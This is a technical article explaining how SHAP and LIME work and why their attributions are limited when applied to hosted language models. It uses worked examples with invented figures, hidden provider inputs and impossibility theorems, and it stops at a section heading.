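# Limits of SHAP and LIME for explaining large hosted models

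## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what a hosted model exposes

SHAP and LIME explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model without using its internal workings. They send the model many altered copies of one input, record how the output changes, and convert those changes into an attribution, a number for each part of the input that represents how much that part contributed to the output. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, before large language models came into general use, and people have since applied both methods to these models.

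Many of those language models are hosted, meaning they run on their provider's servers and customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. For example, a company might use a hosted model to label incoming messages "urgent" or "routine". If the model labels one message "urgent" and the staff on call drop other work to handle it, a customer whose message had to wait may ask why. The company did not train the model and has no copy of it. It has only the message, the label, and the ability to send more messages.

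Suppose the message has three phrases: A, "the payment page is down"; B, "since about nine"; and C, "please call me back". The company sends the model all eight versions of the message that result from keeping or deleting each phrase, always with its instruction ("label this message"). For each version, it records the probability that the model gives to "urgent". The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

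| Phrases kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Each shortened version is a perturbed prompt, a copy of the original input with some parts removed or replaced. The score is the probability of "urgent", and the baseline is the message with all three phrases removed. The full message scores 0.90 and the baseline scores 0.10, and both methods are meant to divide the difference of 0.80 among A, B and C.

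### LIME

A linear model is easy to interpret because its prediction is a weighted sum of the input features, with one coefficient for each. Large models are far from linear overall, but near a particular input, a linear approximation may be accurate enough to be useful. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is based on this idea.

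1. The user splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches in an image. A string of ones and zeros then describes any copy; 101 is the message with A and C kept and B deleted.
2. LIME draws copies at random, first choosing how many parts to keep and then which. It sends each copy to the model and records the score.
3. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that lightly edited copies count for more than heavily edited ones.
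4. LIME fits a linear model to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation $\xi(x)$ of an input $x$ is the simple model $g$, out of a family $G$ of simple models, that minimises an error term plus a penalty for complexity:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

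Here $f$ is the large model, $z$ is a perturbed prompt and $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros. $D$ is a distance (for text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance), and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. In practice, the penalty $\Omega$ limits the explanation to at most $K$ words. Lasso picks the $K$ words, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

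With only eight possible copies, the company can skip the random drawing and the cap. If every copy has equal weight, as is effectively the case when $\sigma$ is very large, the fit gives A 0.625, B 0.025 and C 0.175, with an intercept of 0.10. If instead each deleted phrase cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 0.616, 0.016 and 0.136. The message and the model are the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the choice of $\sigma$. C's coefficient falls by more than a fifth because C adds 0.20 to most copies but only 0.10 to a message that already contains A and B, and the steeper weighting counts that last comparison more heavily.

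The fit is also inexact. In the equal-weight version, the linear model predicts 0.925 for the full message, where the real score is 0.90. This error is small, but it can be large on a real prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model being explained is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model reproduces the scores of the sampled copies and showing the user the result. The choice of parts is a second limit. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. A message's language or tone is similarly hard to explain when the parts are words.

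Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, used a LIME-like regression to measure how well a sum of separate effects fits two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They put the query "3+2=" at the end of 8,192 prompts, each with a different combination of instructions and worked examples, some of which were wrong examples. The separate effects of the prompt parts accounted for 72% of the variation in performance in one model and 77% in the other. One score per part therefore could not capture roughly a quarter of the variation on this simple sum. The fit could be better or worse for a working prompt with pages of instructions.

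LIME can still be useful despite these limits, as an example in its original paper shows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure could not. Its explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post's header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

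### The Shapley value

SHAP starts from an older problem. Several players earn a sum together, each combination of them would have earned a different sum, and they want a fair division. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. To apply it to a model, let $N$ be the set of $M$ parts of the input and let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

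$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what part $i$ adds when the parts in $S$ are already there. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average of what a phrase adds when the message is built up from nothing, one phrase at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three phrases).

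| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.617 | 0.017 | 0.167 |

The formula reaches the same figures by grouping equal cases. For A, with the sets in the order none, B, C, and B with C:

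$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.70) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) \approx 0.617$$

Each row of the table sums to 0.80, so the means do too (the rounded figures sum to 0.801). Adding the baseline score of 0.10 gives the model's score of 0.90. The phrase about the payment page accounts for about 77% of the difference between the two scores.

A Shapley value is an average over versions of the message, most of which nobody sent, so it can differ from the effect of deleting a phrase from the message the company received. B has a positive value, but deleting "since about nine" from the full message doesn't change the score, because A and C together already score 0.90. B's credit comes entirely from comparing A and B with A alone, and neither of those is the full message. The gap is larger for C, which has a value of 0.167, while deleting it from the full message lowers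 the score by 0.10.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this division to LIME and named the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each part that is present. They then proved that, within this form, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the constant and the numbers to add up to the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness requires a part that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a part contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever else is present, its number in the first model must not be lower. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and with them the method can violate consistency or local accuracy, as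 the 0.925 in the example does the latter.

The proof gives a unique answer only once the user has defined $v(S)$, including what it means for a part to be absent. In the example, absent phrases are deleted. The company could instead have replaced each missing phrase with phrases from other customers' messages and averaged the scores, or used only replacements that plausibly occur alongside the phrases it kept. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in that last way, then simplify the calculation by assuming that the parts are independent, which phrases in a message are not. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that replacing a part regardless of context and replacing it in keeping with context give the same Shapley values only when the parts are independent. They conclude from their survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The definition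 of absence is one such assumption, so the Shapley value of phrase A is meaningful only when a specific baseline, such as deletion, is stated.

### Kernel SHAP

The exact formula needs a score for every subset of parts. That is 8 scores for three phrases and 1,048,576 for twenty, so for prompts of any length an estimate has to do. Lundberg and Lee's estimate for models of any kind, Kernel SHAP, is a weighted linear regression like LIME's with a different weight on each copy. For a copy that keeps $|z'|$ of the $M$ parts, the weight is

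$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

and Kernel SHAP finds the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\Big(v(z') - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z'_i\Big)^2$$

The weight is infinite for the empty message and the full message. In practice, these weights are enforced as hard constraints that $\phi_0$ must equal the baseline's score and that $\phi_0$ plus all the other numbers must equal the full message's score. The regression has no penalty for complexity.

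With three phrases, the six partial messages all have weight 1/3 in the fit. The three fitted values must total 0.80, so each can be estimated in two ways, from what the phrase adds to an empty message and from what the full message loses without it. The two estimates are both 0.60 for A, both 0 for B, and 0.20 and 0.10 for C. Least squares on these estimates alone would give their averages, 0.60, 0 and 0.15, which total only 0.75. To satisfy the constraint, the fit adds the missing 0.05 in equal shares, about 0.017 per phrase. This gives 0.617, 0.017 and 0.167, the exact Shapley values.

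With more parts, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the copies instead of all of them, so its results are estimates with sampling error. The weights also start to differ. With ten parts, a copy that keeps either one part or nine has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives a nearly empty message as much weight as a nearly complete one, so "local" means something different for each method.

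### What a customer has to work with

SHAP and LIME work on hosted models because they require only sending altered copies of an input and recording a score for each. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), the Bank of England economists Anesti, Hill and Joseph had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the Bank's household survey on inflation through OpenAI's API (the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model). Each prompt described an invented respondent and gave recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. The model picked one of the survey's answer ranges, which the economists converted to a number. They then used a Shapley decomposition to divide that number among the pieces of price information. Food prices strongly affected the answers, as they do with human respondents, but the economists also found that the model lacked a consistent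 understanding of how consumer prices work. Their setup suited this analysis because the parts were few and separate, the economists had written all the instructions, and the answers were already close to numerical.

Outside access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model through an external interface and observe its outputs without inspecting its weights, activations or intermediate computations. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and activations are the numbers the model computes while producing a particular output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines white-box access as including weights, activations, gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input or the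 weights change) and the ability to train the model further. It uses grey-box for partial access to internals, including log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to a token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the same three terms to classify access to the whole system around a model, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify access to the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's typical grey-box party is a deployer, a firm that uses a provider's model in its own work. It has its own prompts, document store and logs, but not the model's weights. The company with the urgent message therefore has grey-box access under their scheme and black-box access under Charnock and colleagues'. Anyone who reads "grey-box" in a contract or an audit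 report needs to check which meaning is intended.

For an attribution, the division looks roughly like this.

| Element | Customer's access | Bearing on an attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own messages, instructions and documents | Full | These are the parts to switch on and off |
| The model's answer | Full, after any filtering | The score comes from it |
| Log-probabilities | With some models only | They give a graded score instead of a bare label |
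| Reasoning text before the answer | Often none, or a summary | It shapes the answer |
| The provider's added instructions and filters | Usually none | They shape the answer, and the customer cannot switch them off |
| Weights, activations, gradients | None | Gradient-based attribution and internal analysis need them |

The essay *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains simply why the top of the table is enough to begin with. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-probability of one chosen token, such as "urgent", can serve as the score. If a provider withholds log-probabilities, the customer has to build a cruder score from the answer itself.

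The last row rules out most competing methods. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, needs gradients at many points between the baseline and the input, and ordinary queries don't return gradients. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call methods that work without internals "the only viable option" for closed models. They ran both LIME and Kernel SHAP on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 1,000 perturbed prompts for each explanation. At that number of queries, cost becomes a serious obstacle. SHAP and LIME are also not the only methods that work without internals, since a customer can look for the smallest edit that flips the label. Some hosted models also have public weights. Liu and colleagues queried one of these, DeepSeek V3, through its provider's API, but a customer with enough hardware could run such a model and compute gradients on it.

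SHAP and LIME produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that they work separately from the model and explain an output after the model has produced it. Here they use only inputs and outputs. Internal analysis, or interpretability in the strict sense, studies the model's weights and activations to find how it computes the output. A customer without access to the weights or activations cannot do this.

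### Inputs that the customer does not control

A hosted model often receives more than the company's instruction and the three phrases assumed in the example so far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), its public statement of how its models should behave, says that OpenAI may insert system messages into the input to steer the model. These messages outrank anything that a developer (OpenAI's word for an API customer) writes, and the document acknowledges that developers may not know that the messages exist or what they contain. Some OpenAI models also write a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and customers see either a summary of it or nothing.

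Customers have caught such additions with simple tests. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and got the right date back (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). The model could have gotten the date only from text that someone else had added. When he supplied his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. He also reproduced what another user claimed to have extracted as the full hidden text, including a setting for answer length, but could not confirm it.

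In a February 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer described how an added date disrupted tests that had to take place on a fixed day. The developer instructed four models to behave as though it were 6 February. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models followed the instruction. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 12 February, and its output said that the system message took precedence over the developer's instruction. This is one informal test, and the explanation is the model's own, but the different answer is hard to account for without the added text. For the company with the urgent message, "since about nine" may have a different effect depending on the date and time the provider adds to the prompt.

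Let $x$ stand for the text that the company can alter and $h$ for everything else that goes into the result. The score is then $F(x, h)$, and SHAP divides up

$$F(x, h) - F(\varnothing, h)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the message with its phrases deleted. The hidden part $h$ appears in both terms and gets no share. Its influence does not disappear, though. Some of it sits in the baseline's 0.10, and some of it sits inside the numbers for A, B and C. Suppose the provider's hidden text includes an instruction to take reports of outages seriously. Phrase A might owe most of its 0.617 to that instruction and score far lower without it, yet the attribution credits the phrase with the whole amount. The same would happen with an instruction that the company wrote itself and left out of the list of parts, but the company can repair that by adding its own instruction to the list and computing again.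 It has no such remedy for the provider's text.

Sometimes $h$ changes between copies. Many systems fetch documents in response to a message and add them to the prompt. If deleting phrase A also changes which documents the search returns, then A's attribution mixes the effect of the phrase with the effect of the documents it brought in. A deployer that runs its own search can freeze the documents and attribute over them separately, but a customer whose provider does the searching may be unable to do either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the provider may also send requests to different models without announcing it (hidden routing) or silently update the model. Text that a user sent may also never reach the model. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT drops some content from long conversations before processing them, and the user may not know which parts remain. A part that the model never received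 will get an attribution near zero, just like a part that it received but that made no difference.

The separate filters that providers run on inputs and outputs also distort the scores. Charnock and colleagues warn evaluators that guardrails on a deployed model can hide the model's own capabilities. Filters affect attribution because deleting words produces odd text. If the middle of a harmless complaint is deleted, the rest may read like a threat, and if a filter blocks that copy, the company records a refusal instead of a probability. Dropping the blocked copies biases the regression towards the ones that passed. Scoring the blocked copies as "not urgent" attributes the filter's effect to the phrases.

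## Which questions an attribution can answer

Even if the company could read every hidden instruction, switch off the filters and compute exact Shapley values for its outage message, it would still need to know what the customer meant by "why". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes two typical recipients of explanations. A loan applicant wants to know whether earning more would be enough to get the loan, and a doctor wants to know how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change the predicted outcome. Both ask what would change the result. An equality officer may instead ask whether the model uses a forbidden feature, such as a customer's nationality, and the customer whose message had to wait may ask whether the model treats similar messages alike.

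A Shapley value answers a narrower question, because it averages what a part adds over many versions of the message that nobody sent. In the outage example, it is still a fair guide to what deleting a phrase would do, because the phrases' effects are nearly additive. The company could not have learned from the three attributions alone that the effects were nearly additive.

### Two models with the same attribution

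Take two small models with two features, each valued −1 or 1. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a business account and −1 for a private one, and let $x_2$ be 1 for a message sent in working hours and −1 for one sent at night. Model $f$ multiplies the features and model $g$ averages them:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2, \qquad g(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
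| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The baseline is uniform, so all four rows are equally likely and each model's average output is 0. Both models output 1 for a business customer writing in working hours. In $f$, fixing one feature at 1 and averaging over the other still gives 0, so the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½. In $g$, each feature contributes ½ in either order, so its Shapley value is also ½.

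The two models have identical attributions but behave differently. Flipping both features leaves $f$ at 1 and takes $g$ to −1, so a private customer writing at night gets the same treatment as the business customer from $f$ and the opposite treatment from $g$. Flipping only the account type takes $f$ from 1 to −1 and $g$ from 1 to 0. A reader can't infer any of this from the attributions of ½ and ½, but can distinguish the two models with a single query at (−1, −1).

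LIME can fail on the same pair. If each flipped feature cuts a copy's weight to a third, a linear fit in $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives coefficients of ½ and ½ for both models. The fit reproduces $g$ exactly but captures only 40% of the weighted variation in $f$, so a user who sees the coefficients without the error can't tell that the fit to $f$ is poor. With equal weights, the coefficients for $f$ fall to zero while those for $g$ stay at ½.

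### Why the user may do no better than guessing

The pair is a small case of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved it for every attribution method that satisfies two axioms. Completeness is Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy in another form: the numbers must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline distribution $\mu$. Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. For models $F$ and $G$ and an input $x$:

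$$\sum_i \phi_i(F) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[F(X)]$$

$$\phi_i(aF+bG) = a\,\phi_i(F) + b\,\phi_i(G)$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. LIME's numbers need not add up to the difference, so the theorem does not cover LIME.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for instance that raising a feature raises the score or that raising it lowers the score. The user sees the attribution and chooses a hypothesis by any rule at all. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "raises", and specificity is the probability of correctly answering "lowers", each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem is that

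$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A biased coin that lands on "raises" 70% of the time, regardless of the model, already achieves this, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

For a model with one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the score at the input minus the average score. If the score at the input is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the attribution is 0.2. Two models can share these values even if one's score rises around the input and the other's falls, as long as their scores far from the input compensate. The user sees 0.2 for both, so any rule based on the attribution must treat the two models identically. Adding single-feature models together extends the construction to several features, since linearity means their attributions also add.

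The construction depends on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine a chosen behaviour near the input with compensating behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must put some weight on the region where the compensating behaviour occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous inputs and add a remark on discrete ones.

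The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often trained models behave this badly or give an error rate for any particular model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers have already seen many explanation methods fail in practice.

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) identified a separate obstacle to using attributions as advice about what to change. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would help, and robust if a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the attribution. They proved that no attribution method can in general be both, and gave counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For example, if a model accepts values below 2 and above 8, the shortest route to acceptance is down for someone at 4.9 and up for someone at 5.1. Between those two values, an attribution must either jump from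 one direction to the other, which makes it not robust, or pass through zero, where it indicates no direction.

### Forbidden features

A non-zero Shapley value shows that a forbidden phrase affected the model's score for at least one copy of the input, provided the value is exact and the company deletes absent phrases. If the model ignores the phrase, adding it never changes the score, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero and so is the value. If the company instead fills the gaps with text that suits the phrases it kept, even an ignored phrase can get a non-zero value, because keeping it changes what goes into the gaps.

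A Shapley value of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature. Suppose a message consists of a complaint and a mention of the customer's nationality. The score is 0 for the empty message, 0.2 for the nationality alone, 0.4 for the complaint alone and 0.2 for both. The nationality raises the score by 0.2 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.2 when it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. But deleting it from the full message doubles the score. A zero for the word "Polish" also doesn't show that the model ignores nationality, because the model may infer it from a surname.

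Even an exact, non-zero Shapley value can mislead about a particular decision. For example, a model might request a follow-up call (output 1) only when an applicant lives abroad and exactly one of three documents is missing. An applicant who lives abroad sends all three documents, so the model requests no call (output 0). Anyone who sends all three gets this result, so living abroad made no difference. Yet if all sixteen combinations of the four yes-or-no features are equally likely, living abroad has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each document.

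*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) works through a decision tree with the same defect. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction by itself. The feature with the largest absolute Shapley value in the tree is in no such set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found them in SHAP's estimates too, so they are not confined to exact values. These results apply directly to phrases that are either present or absent. They show that the ranking can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong for a language model.

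Part of the dispute is about which question the equality officer is asking. The officer can correctly conclude from the 0.172 that the follow-up model uses residence at least sometimes, but an applicant would be wrong to read the same number as the reason for this decision.

Readers can also mistake a large attribution for evidence that a feature is associated with the outcome, when it shows only that the model uses the feature. Suppose one measurement contains a useful signal plus noise, and a second contains only the noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first, so the second affects the model's output even though it has no statistical association with the outcome. Statisticians call such a measurement a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give non-zero importance to suppressor variables.

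### Similar cases, and what an explanation rules out

To find out whether a model treats similar cases alike, a user has to apply the explanation of one case to another. Günther and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail for a model that predicts heart disease. For one 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Most patients of about that age have values between roughly −0.3 and −0.1, so this value is typical. In another example, however, a patient's 50 nearest neighbours include people of nearly the same age, some with positive values and some with negative ones.

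Plotting SHAP values for many patients reveals this instability, but the plot can also mislead. In one case, the SHAP values for age rise with age, but the model's prediction for a patient falls when Günther and colleagues raise that patient's age and hold everything else fixed. The plot shows only age's share of the prediction. Changing the age can also change the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and those changes together can outweigh the change in age's share.

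SHAP values follow changes in the prediction exactly only if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of one feature each. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version for a limited region. If the variance that remains in a feature's SHAP value once the feature's own value is known averages at most $\varepsilon$, for each of the $d$ features, then some additive model matches the real one in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and a remaining standard deviation of 0.01 for each, the root-mean-square error could still be as large as 0.1.

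In earlier work, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked whether a single explanation reveals anything about a model beyond its prediction. They start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Seeing the prediction at a point $x_0$ rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may rule out more:

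$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Ruling out a few odd functions is too easy a test, so they require the remaining set to be less complex. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ points at random, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average result is the Rademacher complexity:

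$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient determine the function exactly. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no functions beyond those the prediction already excludes.

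The results depend heavily on what the user knows beforehand. In the table, a weak counterfactual is any input with a different label. A strong counterfactual is the closest such input, so every closer input has the original label.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with bounded output | Gradients are bounded and change slowly |
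| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | The tree has limited depth, or the function has limited steepness and the user also learns the score at the counterfactual |
| Strong counterfactual | (no such case among these classes) | It is informative even for the large classes in this column's neighbour |

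The proofs all show that the model can vary while the explanation stays the same. For gradients, one can change a function only in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$ to give it the required gradient there. The argument for SHAP is less obvious because SHAP values at $x_0$ depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit arbitrary labels inside tiny regions that avoid all those points, while the rest of the tree keeps the average unchanged.

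The result for sums of single-feature trees is surprising because these models are additive and SHAP recovers their components exactly. But SHAP recovers each component only at the patient's own value. If the age component can jump at any age, knowing its value at 43 doesn't help predict its value at 44.

A user can make an attribution informative again by learning more about the model or getting a richer explanation. The 2025 paper proves that, for functions with bounded gradients, a gradient becomes informative once it comes with a region in which it changes only slowly. Günther and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for SHAP values, provided that the region has positive probability and the permitted variation is small enough. They propose reporting such guarantees on "explanation cards". A perfect anchor, which is a rule describing a region where the label never changes, is also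 informative. All these remedies cover a whole region.

Strong counterfactuals also do this, but finding them takes a lot of computation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed complexity results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* and found that generating counterfactual explanations is computationally hard in many cases. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, even approximating them is hard. Practical tools search for a nearby input with a different label and stop when they find one, so they return weak counterfactuals.

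### What carries over to text

Günther and colleagues work with tabular data in which features take continuous values. They say that their results also apply to images but do not study particular kinds of data. Phrases do not vary continuously, so proofs that change a function within a tiny neighbourhood do not transfer directly to a message with three phrases. Their definition also gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on the class of functions considered. A hosted language model is not an arbitrary function, and a user who knew how regular it was could learn more from each attribution, but customers rarely know this about a model they can only query.

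The underlying problem does carry over, because it arises whenever there are more unknowns than equations. The company knows the score of the full outage message but not the scores of the other seven versions. The three Shapley values give only three equations for those seven scores, so many different models fit. The table shows the original model beside another with exactly the same Shapley values.

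| Phrases kept | Original model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A, C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The other model scores every two-phrase message 0.30 lower. Each phrase adds 0.30 less when it is added second and 0.30 more when it is added third. These changes cancel, so the attributions stay at 0.617, 0.017 and 0.167. But deleting B, "since about nine", from the full message lowers the score by 0.30, whereas it made no difference in the original model. If the company treats scores above 0.70 as urgent, the deletion changes the outcome only in this second model.

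In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative if the model is constant within each cell of a known grid. Phrases that are either present or absent resemble a grid with two cells per feature, so an attribution over phrases may well pass this formal test. But passing is of little use for a long prompt, because with twenty phrases there are only twenty equations for 1,048,575 unknown scores.

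In practice, the effects of the phrases may add up, in which case the twenty numbers are enough to predict all the other scores. Lauziere and colleagues' regression gives some idea of how far this holds, since separate effects left roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained. An attribution may therefore be a decent guide for many prompts and badly wrong for some, and a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell which prompts are which.

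Günther and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME explain a single decision by probing the model on other inputs. This is their reply to the objection that an explanation only has to account for one decision and need not reveal how the model behaves elsewhere. An explanation limited to one decision would also leave out most of what people want to know. "What would change the result?" and "Are similar cases treated alike?" are both questions about inputs other than the one being explained.

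### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that once the user has defined the task concretely, evaluating the model many times can outperform more complex attribution methods. Like SHAP and LIME, direct querying runs the model on altered copies of the input, but the user chooses the copies to suit the question and keeps the individual outputs, which an attribution would average.

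Any example numbers for a message with twenty phrases would hold only if the model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, which hosted models do not always do.

| Question | Test | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Would deleting any single phrase change the label? | Delete each phrase in turn | 21 |
| Would deleting any three or fewer phrases change it? | Try every such combination | 1,351 |
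| Does changing the stated nationality change the label in at least 1% of messages? | Change it in 300 messages and compare | 600 |
| In what share of messages does it change the label, to within 5 percentage points? | Change it in 738 messages and compare | 1,476 |

The search over combinations of three or fewer phrases gives the same kind of guarantee as a strong counterfactual. If no combination changes the label, the company knows that changing it takes at least four deletions. The number of queries grows quickly, since allowing a fourth deletion adds another 4,845.

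The nationality tests need a random sample of the messages the company receives. If none of 300 labels changes, the true rate of label changes is below 1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would show no changes only about 5% of the time. The sample size of 738 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, also at 95% confidence. These tests address the equality officer's question across many customers, which an attribution for one message cannot do.

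Testing many features at once takes more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove bounds on the number, which come to about 20,000 queries for ten features. That is twenty times the 1,000 perturbed prompts that Liu and colleagues used for each explanation of GPT-4o. By Hoeffding's inequality, the company needs 1,199 messages in eleven versions each, or 13,189 queries, to estimate the effects of ten features to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all ten estimates together. It can use the results to answer every customer who asks the same question, whereas each new message needs its own attribution.

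Direct querying also has limits. Replacing "Polish" with "British" tests that word but leaves the surname unchanged. Deleting a phrase shows what happens without it, but the customer may want to know what would have happened with different wording. The company also has to think of a feature before testing it, and an attribution can suggest where to look. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, LIME drew attention to the message headers. Deleting the headers from a sample of posts would then show how many predictions depended on them.

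## Turning a prompt and a written answer into something SHAP or LIME can score

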